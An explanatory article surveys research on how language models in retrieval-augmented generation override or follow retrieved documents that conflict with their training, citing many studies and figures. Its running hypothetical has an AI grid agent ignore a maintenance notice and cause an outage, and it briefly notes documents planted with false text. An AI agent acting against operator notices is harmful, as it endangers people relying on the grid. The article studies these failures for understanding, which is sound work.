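# Retrieved evidence ignored by language models in retrieval-augmented generation

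## How retrieval-augmented generation uses documents, and what ignoring one means

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a document store. A program searches the store and puts the passages it finds into the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. Developers use the method because a model's training stops at some date and never covers private text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of what a model cannot have learned. Replacing a document is also far cheaper than retraining a model.

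All of this assumes that the model uses the passages. Sometimes it does not, and its answer is much the same as it would have been without them.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions as well as write text, runs part of a power grid. Before routing power, it searches the operator's documents and retrieves a notice that line 12 is under maintenance and must carry no load. The agent's training data describes line 12 as carrying full load. The agent loads the line despite the notice and causes an outage.

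### From document store to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term, and their system still shows the parts clearly. Their store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. When a question came in, a second encoder turned it into an embedding too, and the retriever scored every chunk against it:

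$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a chunk, and **q**(*x*) and **d**(*z*) are their embeddings. Chunks whose embeddings are similar to the question's get high scores. Only the few highest-scoring chunks (five or ten during training) went to the language model.

The model then wrote the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passage and whatever it had already written. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of those steps:

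$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Lewis and colleagues ran this for each of the top passages and combined the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval score. Most systems now take the simpler approach of pasting all the passages into the prompt next to the question and leaving the model unchanged, which Tang and colleagues describe as the default. The model's context window is the prompt and anything else the model can read while producing its answer.

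The passage appears in the formula only as a condition, to the right of the bar. It can change the probability of each next token, but the formula doesn't guarantee a large change, or any change at all.

Working systems add more steps. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes pipelines that rewrite the user's question before searching, re-rank the results, and trim them to fit the prompt. Chunk size also matters, because chunks that are too small lack the answers to some questions and chunks that are too large add noise. In newer agent systems, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

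### What the model brings from training

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without documents. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues saw their own system use it. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned the novel *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage containing the title strongly influenced the word "Sun". After that, the influence of any particular passage faded, and the weights alone were enough to finish the title.

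Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. Only attention moves information between positions in the text, so a word in the maintenance notice can affect a word in the answer only through attention. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and adds associations learned in training.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out what those associations look like. A feed-forward layer computes

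$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

where **x** represents the text so far. Each row of *K*, a key, responds to some pattern in that text. The matching row of *V*, a value, raises the probability of particular next tokens, and in the upper layers these tend to be tokens that followed the pattern in training. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the training text that triggered each one most strongly. The readers found a recognisable pattern for every key. One responded to text about television shows, another to phrases that end in a range of times. Hundreds of these memories fire at once in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single memory in it. The output is a sum of many small pushes.

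In the grid example, associations from training push the model towards "full load" while attention brings in "no load" from the notice, and both are added to the same running total. This is a simplification. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that in one set of experiments, removing most of the feed-forward neurons did not change the model's predictions much. Augenstein's group suspects that the attention weights also hold knowledge.

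### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort knowledge conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, such as when two notices about line 12 give different dates. An intra-memory conflict lies entirely within the model's weights, and it shows when rewording a question changes the model's answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes intra-memory conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training data, and says context-memory conflicts are easier to influence from outside because someone can change the context.

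Xu and colleagues name two main causes of context-memory conflict. The first is that training data was correct when it was collected but has since gone out of date. The second is that the documents contain false text, sometimes put there on purpose. Line 12 is an example of the first cause. RAG makes such conflicts unavoidable because it supplies the new fact and leaves the old one in the weights.

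Real cases can mix these kinds. The agent's search might return both the maintenance notice and an old capacity sheet that lists line 12 at full load. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that when retrieved passages conflict, models lean towards whichever one agrees with their parametric knowledge, whether or not it is correct. The agent would then give the old sheet too much weight.

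### Where a fact can stop on its way to the answer

A wrong answer does not reveal which part of the system failed. As Tang and colleagues point out, a test that scores only final answers mixes up evidence that the system retrieved and ignored with evidence that it never retrieved. Barnett and colleagues drew up a finer list of seven failure points from three systems they had built, but they still have a single entry, "not extracted", for the case where the answer was in the context and the model failed to produce it. That is too coarse for line 12. There are four places where the notice could have stopped:

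1. **In the store but not retrieved.** The notice exists and never enters the context window.
2. **Retrieved but not encoded.** The notice is in the window, but the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, hold no recoverable trace of "line 12, no load".
3. **Encoded but not acknowledged.** A researcher could read the fact from the activations. The agent's reasoning and answer never mention it.
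4. **Acknowledged but not acted on.** The agent writes that line 12 is under maintenance, and loads it.

A fact is *overridden* when it is in the context window and bears on the answer but does not determine it. That happened here if the notice was in the window and the agent loaded the line anyway, but not if the notice was never retrieved.

*MemAudit* (2026) applies a simple check for retrieval failures to the long-term memory of AI agents, by dumping the whole store and comparing it with the results of an ordinary search. Evidence was often in the dump but missing from the search results. Evidence can also be missing because the agent never searches for it. For example, a grid agent could look up the rated capacity of line 12 but never search for maintenance notices. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates such cases from those in which the retriever cannot reach the evidence. Its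 experiment kept a running list of open sub-questions without changing the retriever. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, failures from missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another. The gain was partial because the system also began to settle sub-questions too early, or decline to answer, more often.

The system can also drop a passage after a successful search, when it trims the results to fit the prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this separately, as a packing failure. Retrieving more passages made it more likely that the answer reached the model, but the quality of the model's answers peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

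How much retrieval contributes to RAG failures seems to depend heavily on the system. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested how well agents recall stored events and attributed 81% of the RAG setup's shortfall to retrieval. By contrast, *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) found that on medical questions, models used parametric knowledge over the evidence about four times as often as the evidence itself failed.

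Researchers test whether a model has encoded a retrieved fact by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's activations. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models either 30 documents or 100 pairs of random strings, with the answer in only one of them, and trained a probe on each layer to identify the position of the right item. With the strings, there was always a layer whose probe found the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. Random strings could not have conflicted with anything in the training data, so a model can evidently fail to use a fact in its context window without any such conflict.

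The result is narrow because it comes from small models from 2024, and the probes recovered the fact's location, not its content. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate a document and still fail to integrate it into an answer. A probe that finds nothing would be even weaker evidence, since the fact might be absent or the probe might be poor.

Acknowledgement is easier to observe because it appears in the text. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, responses that noted contradictory evidence were about as likely to end in a dangerous recommendation as responses that did not. Its automated judges overstated the danger, but human ratings supported the general pattern. A model can also use a fact without acknowledging it. An agent that routes power around line 12 without mentioning the notice has still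 used it, so a missing acknowledgement is a sign of a problem only when the action is also wrong.

### Ignoring a document and rejecting it

A model can be right to override a document. Retrieved text can be false, and a system that followed every passage would be easy to mislead.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted false statements in short texts, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked small models for the fact. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials. A model without attention, but with the same size and training data, repeated it in 566. The gap remained on facts that both models could state correctly without the text. Worked examples in the prompt had asked the models to answer only from the text, so the experiment shows copying under instruction more than bad judgement. The results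 still fit the researchers' description of attention as a mechanism that fetches whatever the context associates with the question, without checking whether it is valid.

Suppose the notice about line 12 dates from last spring, and a later entry in the operator's log records that the line has returned to service. An agent that reads both and loads the line for that reason has rejected the notice with good reason, while one that puts the same current through the line without such a reason has ignored it.

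One way to distinguish ignoring a document from rejecting it for good reason is to control whether the document or the model's memory is correct. Jin and colleagues asked eight models questions without documents, then gave them false passages that contradicted their correct answers and true passages that contradicted their incorrect ones. A model that rejected documents for good reasons would keep its correct answers and change its incorrect ones. On Natural Questions, gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model at the time, tended to do the opposite. It kept its answer from memory about 18% of the time when that answer was correct and 51% of the time when it was incorrect.

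Augenstein reports a similar inversion. Ideally, a model would defer to a document on facts that change, such as whether a power line is in service, and keep its own answer on facts that never do. In tests by Augenstein's group, doctored text easily changed models' answers about permanent facts, while facts that change regularly were harder to update from context.

Another way to test whether a model uses a document is to change the document and see whether the answer changes. Tang and colleagues' CounterMem method keeps the rest of the system fixed and either removes the retrieved evidence or supplies evidence that contradicts it. The model's context utilisation is how far its answer moves in the direction the document supports. If the agent loads line 12 whether the notice is present or absent, current or expired, it is ignoring the notice. If the date affects what the agent does, some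 part of the system is using the document.

Researchers have no settled rule for when a model should follow a retrieved document over what it learned in training, and Augenstein calls the question underexplored. The line 12 notice is an easy case, though, because it is current and comes from the operator, and following it is much less disruptive than an outage.

The agent had that notice in its context window but still caused the outage that following it would have prevented. Google DeepMind classes harm as a mistake if the system did not know its outputs would be harmful, and as misalignment if the system knowingly caused the harm against its developer's intent. Was the outage a mistake or misalignment?

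## How often models keep their own answer against a retrieved document

In published studies, the rate at which models keep their own answer when a retrieved document contradicts it ranges from under 2% to 95%. Most of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up their tests.

### Counting kept answers

Researchers usually start by asking a model a question without any document, and treat its answer as the model's parametric knowledge. They then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its first answer, switches to the document's answer, or gives neither. To test the grid agent this way, they would ask what load line 12 can carry, get "full load", then paste in the maintenance notice and ask again.

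Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the usual summary of these counts, the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p_o* is how often the model gives its original answer, and *p_s* is how often it gives the substitute answer from the document. If a model keeps its answer on 30 of 100 questions, switches on 60 and gives neither answer on 10, the ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%.

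The ten "neither" answers drop out of the formula, and real experiments can have many of them. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, summarise the 2021 result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, for a ratio of 27%. That leaves 36% of answers outside the ratio. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these and found that in 19 the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. In one case, they had edited a passage so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile" instead of the correct "the crazy chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

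A low ratio is also ambiguous because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes, the model may never have known the original answer.

The memorisation ratio measures how much a model relies on its training when a document disagrees, not how often the model is correct. Researchers usually make the conflicting document by altering a true one, so the document is usually false. In one passage from the 2021 experiment, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" is correct, and that answer raises its memorisation ratio. Whether relying on training is good depends on whether the model's own answer or the document is true, and in the grid example the document is true.

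### Swapped names, many passages and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by replacing the answer to a question, wherever it appeared in a passage, with another of the same type, such as one person for another or one date for another. Their main model was T5, an early Google language model that they had trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that T5 answered correctly from the original passage. If it still gave the original answer after the replacement, they inferred that it was using memory, though they didn't test it on the questions without a passage.

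The ratio was 27% on questions from Natural Questions whose answers had also appeared in training, and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The lower figure is what one would expect if the model had little to remember. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

Chen and colleagues thought the single passage was unrealistic because most systems at the time retrieved many. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that reads up to 100 passages together, and swapped the name in every passage that contained it. The ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

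The same experiments suggest that most of the difference came from training, rather than from 100 passages outweighing the model's memory at test time. On Natural Questions, a system trained on 100 passages per question but given only one at test time had a ratio of 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a system trained and tested with one passage. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer about half the time, while a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time. A model that trains on passages without the answer learns to answer from memory. The TriviaQA results are less clear-cut, because the number of passages at test time also made some difference (13.3% with one, 8.5% with 100).

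Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the old answer. In one of their examples, the passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead asked eight models for an answer and supporting background, chose a rival answer, and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the rival. They required a separate classifier to confirm that each passage supported its answer, and they dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading the background it had written.

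The models, especially the closed commercial ones, often kept their answers when the passages had swapped names, but they mostly switched when the passages were fluent. When the context held two fluent passages against a model's answer and none for it, the ratio of kept answers ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions built from the public database Wikidata. It reached as high as 44.9% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases where a model kept its answer despite a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not directly contradict the model.

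The ratio rose sharply when the context also included a passage supporting the model's answer. With one passage for the answer and one against, it was between 43% and 65% on PopQA. GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time even when two passages opposed it and only one supported it. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, while GPT-4's barely changed. The grid agent is in the same situation if its search returns both the old capacity sheet and the notice.

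In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares the 2021 and 2023 results and attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were. That fits the findings of Xie and colleagues, who tested coherent and incoherent passages on the same models. But the gap is smaller than he reports. He writes that the 2021 models ignored the document about 47% of the time, compared with 4% for fluent passages, but in the summary by Chen and colleagues, 47% is how often the model *followed* the document. The memorisation ratios are 27% in 2021 and 3.7% for ChatGPT in 2023. Those two models also differ in size and training, so coherence can't explain all of the gap.

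### Five models in 2026

Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests on three closed commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick), using 450 PopQA questions and 9,970 calls to the models. The questions fell into three equal groups based on the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person or work they asked about. The document for each question was a single sentence that stated a randomly drawn wrong answer of the same type as fact, such as the wrong director for a film.

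Each model first answered with no document. It then got the question again in several forms:

- **Sentence alone.** The false sentence comes first, followed by the question.
- **Reminder.** A single message tells the model what it answered before, then gives the sentence and the question.
- **Commitment.** The model's earlier answer appears as its own turn in a conversation. The user then says that a new source disagrees, gives the sentence and asks again.
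- **Own knowledge.** The prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge. This test used 100 of the questions.

The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, so a high figure means little reliance on memory.

| Model | Sentence alone | After commitment | After commitment, best-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
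| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

A single unsupported sentence changed nearly every answer from four of the five models. After committing to an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each adopted the document's answer about 14 points less often. For DeepSeek V3 the drop was more than 40 points, partly because it gave neither its own answer nor the document's about a quarter of the time.

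Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, because the one-message reminder had much less effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (94.2%) and almost none on GPT-5.5 (98.2%). But the commitment prompt also told the model outright that the new source disagreed, which the reminder did not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having already answered from the effect of that warning.

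Either way, the result matters for agents, which often form a plan before they finish searching. If the grid agent writes that it will route power through line 12 before it retrieves the notice, its situation is closer to the commitment test than to the lone sentence.

After committing to an answer, models were less likely to follow a false sentence when its subject was well known. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 71.0% for the best known. (In discussing safety, Jeripity Venkata mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.) Across the five models, each increase of one log unit in page views, or roughly 2.7 times as many views, cut the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. The effect was weakest for Gemini and disappeared under some ways of counting the "neither" answers. The likely reason for the effect is that facts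 about famous subjects appear more often in training data.

He also found that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, which he used as a sign of facts that change, didn't predict anything. Augenstein's group had found that how changeable a fact is matters more than how popular it is. But PopQA mostly asks about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, so it is a poor guide to changeable facts like the load limit on a power line.

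Without a document, the models had answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they later kept were also wrong. In the reminder test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence more often when its own answer had been wrong (83%) than when it had been right (57%). The other four models showed no significant difference.

The bigger limitation is that the document is a single sentence with no date, source or surrounding detail, and it states the answer in almost the same words as the question that follows. A model could reasonably treat it as a premise that the user wants it to accept. Some of the random answers were also absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Several of the documents that Llama 4 Maverick didn't follow were of that sort. A real notice is longer, gives reasons and comes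 with other passages. Jeripity Venkata cautions that results from made-up conflicts don't reliably carry over to documents from real searches.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in these experiments, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The rates above are therefore better evidence about which conditions matter than about how often current models keep their own answer.

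### What the prompt asks for

The prompt's instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same sentence 6% of the time. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were much worse at obeying that instruction.

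If this holds up, it will help developers, since adding a line to the prompt takes little effort. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) give reason for doubt in *Task Matters*. They point out that most earlier tests assumed the model should always follow the passage, and they built a test that puts the same conflict in tasks that call for different sources.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models and GPT-5.2 on questions from two datasets in which each question has at least two documented answers. They asked each model about the possible answers in several phrasings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They paired each remaining question with a passage that agreed with the model, a passage that plausibly contradicted it, or an implausible contradiction that GPT-4o had written. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos,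 a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

GPT-5.2 had trouble both ignoring passages that contradicted its own knowledge and relying on them alone. When instructed to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When instructed to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. The only task that conflict hardly affected was copying a sentence from the passage.

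These results seem to conflict with GPT-5.5's 6%. The models are different, but the documents probably matter more. Sun and colleagues used passages from real sources, and their plausible contradictions were answers that some source supports. Jeripity Venkata used bare sentences with random names, and his prompt warned of errors. A model can easily ignore a random name when told to. It seems to have much more trouble ignoring a passage that makes sense, though it doesn't always follow a nonsensical one. If so, one-sentence tests overstate how well an instruction can control which source a model uses.

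Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation to the contradicting passage. This raised accuracy when models were supposed to answer from the passage and lowered it when they were supposed to answer from their own knowledge. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the first task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the second. Repeating the passage to the same length also made models rely on it more, but lowered accuracy less on the second task.

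The same reliance on memory can distort the measurements, because many researchers have a language model grade the answers, and it may mark an answer wrong even when the answer follows the document. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this, as the task required, but GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the human graders agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

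### Confidence, and documents that are true

Almost all of these tests used false documents, or documents that were no truer than the model's own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also included true ones in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with the excerpt that answers it. They then made false versions of each excerpt, from slightly wrong to ridiculous. For example, the name Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface, and a drug dose might become 20% higher or ten times higher.

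Some excerpts were true and some false, which allowed separate counts of how often a model kept a right answer against a false document and a wrong answer against a true one. GPT-4o kept its right answers 32.7% of the time and switched to the false document 60.8% of the time, for a memorisation ratio of 35%. When it was wrong and the document was right, it kept its answer only 4.1% of the time, for a ratio of 4%. Claude Opus, the best performer, had ratios of 65% and 4%. Even for a system meant to use documents, a higher ratio is better when the document is false, because the model is keeping a right answer.

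None of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested in *ClashEval* kept a wrong answer against a true document more than 7.4% of the time. One of the six was a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for which Jin and colleagues found a rate of 51% on Natural Questions. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. *ClashEval* includes news that models could not have learned in training, so many of the wrong answers were probably guesses.

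Wu and colleagues found that models followed a retrieved document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The study measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The effect is consistent but not large. Even the steepest slope implies a difference of only 45 points between no confidence and complete confidence, so a developer could not predict from confidence alone which documents a model will override.

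Models were also less likely to follow a document the further its answer was from their own. This is sensible when documents contain typing errors, since a tenfold overdose is more obviously wrong than a dose 20% too high. It could be a problem for safety notices, because the ones that matter most in an emergency may look the most like errors. For example, if the training data has a line at full load, a notice that the line must carry no load is about as far as possible from the model's answer. Wu and colleagues did not test warnings, so this is an extrapolation.

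### How the question is worded

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, re-ran an earlier experiment on 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it what the capital of Poland is. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets on five other topics, such as who founded a company or wrote a book.

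Larger models kept their own answers more often, as in 2021, but model families varied widely. Some of this is because some models never knew the answer. Several of the smaller ones could not name any book's author without a document, so their low rates on that topic do not show that they prefer documents. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Further training after the initial training on text did not consistently raise or lower the rate. On average, it made Qwen3 models keep their answers 13 points less often and the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 keep them 21 points more often.

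The wording of the question mattered more than all of this. With the false statement unchanged, Qwen3-14B kept its own answer on 0% of the prompts about capitals when asked the plain question, and on 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete.

Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. All 31 models then followed the false claim more often, by a median of 19 points, which supports Xie and colleagues' finding on a much wider set of models. Factors other than coherence may also contribute. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the short statement but put a paragraph on plant cells between it and the question, Pythia-2.8B, a research model, followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

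A model can follow a document without understanding it. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model preferred the city in the prompt 97% of the time, about as often as without the "not", so it was copying a nearby name. The largest Pythia model did respond to the negation, preferring that city 51% of the time without the "not" and 9% with it. A notice about line 12 depends on this kind of word, and a test that only swaps one name for another would not show whether a model had missed it.

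The experiment limited each answer to ten tokens and used no chat format, so it is a harsh test of models that normally reason before they answer. Still, the rate varied by 95 points within one model, so no single figure describes how often that model overrides documents. An operator who wanted a rate for the grid agent would need to measure it with the agent's own prompts and the kind of notices it retrieves.

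## Conflicts with documents that real searches return

Researchers invented most of the documents in those experiments, and some were only a sentence long. A grid operator's search returns text that people wrote for other purposes, and much of it doesn't answer the question. In tests with real text, models rarely keep a wrong answer when a single correct passage contradicts it. They keep it more often when the passage also mentions the wrong answer, as documents about a change often do.

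### What a search returns

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a dataset called DRUID from real claims and search results. They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, such as one that the coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. For each claim they kept the fact-checker's summary, searched Google and Bing, and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant text from up to four web pages. This gave 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Paid annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it, or was insufficient to settle it.

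Half of the passages (2,730) were insufficient. Another 1,760 refuted the claim, 909 supported it, and 91 were irrelevant. Invented datasets contain no insufficient passages because their makers write every passage to state an answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites another study in which about 70% of the passages from a commercial search engine lacked the answer.

Conflicts with the model's memory were also rarer in DRUID than in two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, the latter from Xie and colleagues' experiment with fluent passages. CounterFact pairs false claims, such as that Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC, with sentences that either repeat them or give the correct fact. Hagström's group asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to judge each claim without a passage, and counted a conflict when its answer contradicted the passage. Its answers contradicted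 97.41% of the passages that supported the claim in CounterFact and 58.09% of those in DRUID.

Those two figures understate the difference because they leave out the refuting passages. Llama disagreed with only 7.10% of those in DRUID. It called the claim false in about 80% of the DRUID pairs with a clear stance, so it would disagree with most supporting passages and agree with most refuting ones. The published counts give an overall conflict rate of about 24% for DRUID's passages with a clear stance and 12% for all its pairs, compared with 50% in both invented datasets.

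Real passages often contradict each other. In DRUID, 451 of the 1,329 claims have at least one passage in favour and one against. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that for 57.2% of real questions, the retrieved web paragraphs contradict each other. This matters because Xie and colleagues found that models kept their own answers far more often when one of the passages supported those answers. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a similar problem in HoH, a test whose document store holds both outdated and current documents about the same fact. The outdated documents made answers worse even when the system had also retrieved the current ones.

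### Measuring how far an answer moves

A count of final answers misses smaller shifts, such as a model becoming less sure of a claim that it still calls true. To measure context utilisation more finely, Hagström and colleagues introduced the accumulated context usage (ACU) score. The model judges a claim as "True", "False" or "None" (for "cannot tell"), once without the passage and once with it. For each of the three answers, the score takes the change in probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

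$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_{\text{with}}(t) - P_{\text{without}}(t)}{1 - P_{\text{without}}(t)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_{\text{with}}(t) - P_{\text{without}}(t)}{P_{\text{without}}(t)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

The ACU score is the average of these changes, with a sign for the direction the passage supports:

$$\mathrm{ACU} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{t} D(t)\,\Delta(t)$$

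*D*(*t*) is +1 for an answer the passage should make more likely and −1 for one it should make less likely. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a passage refutes a claim, so "False" should rise and the other two answers should fall:

- "False" goes from 0.2 to 0.6. It could have risen by 0.8 and rose by 0.4, so it contributes +0.5.
- "True" goes from 0.7 to 0.35. It lost half of its probability, as it should, so it contributes +0.5.
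- "None" goes from 0.1 to 0.05. It also lost half, so it contributes +0.5.

The ACU score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. One drawback of the score is that the drop of 0.05 in "None" counts as much as the drop of 0.35 in "True".

### When a model moves away from the passage

A negative score means that the probabilities moved, on balance, against the passage, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. The table gives average scores for Llama and Pythia 6.9B, with the published sums divided by three to match the formula.

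| Dataset | Llama, refuting passages | Llama, supporting passages | Pythia, refuting passages | Pythia, supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| ConflictQA | −0.07 | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| DRUID | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

All the negative averages come from invented passages that refute a claim. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the artificial text is the cause. CounterFact's sentences were much harder for the models to predict than real passages, which may have made the models less able to use them. ConflictQA's claims came from an earlier Llama model, so its refuting passages contradict what a similar model had already learned.

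A negative score can mean that the model became less certain, rather than more likely to call the claim true. One CounterFact claim is that Airbus produces the Honda SFX, and the passage correctly names Honda. Llama's probability for "True" stayed at 0.20, but "False" fell from 0.64 to 0.37 and "None" rose from 0.16 to 0.42, for a score of about −0.24. Llama's negative average on ConflictQA has the same cause, since "True" became less likely there. Pythia's average on ConflictQA is a clearer case of repulsion, because passages that refuted a claim made Pythia more likely to call it true.

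Real text can also have this effect. One DRUID passage began by confirming that carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere faster than at any time in the last 50,000 years. The passage lowered the probability Llama gave to "True" from 0.67 to 0.26.

More often, a real passage led Llama to drop its answer without adopting the opposite one. Of the 909 claims with supporting passages, Llama called 528 false without the passage and 124 false with it. The number it called true rose by only 130, while the number of "None" answers rose by 274. A grid agent that reacted this way to the notice would stop believing that line 12 can carry full load without concluding that it must carry none, so its next action would depend on how it handles uncertainty.

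The scores also depend on the prompt. In the runs behind the table, the prompt with a passage asked Llama whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. A model can answer that by reading the passage, whatever answer it would give without it. When a plainer prompt asked whether the claim was true based on the evidence, Llama's average over all DRUID passages fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This moved DRUID from slightly above the two invented datasets to below them (both at 0.19). The study's claim that invented passages inflate context utilisation therefore holds for Llama only with the plainer prompt.

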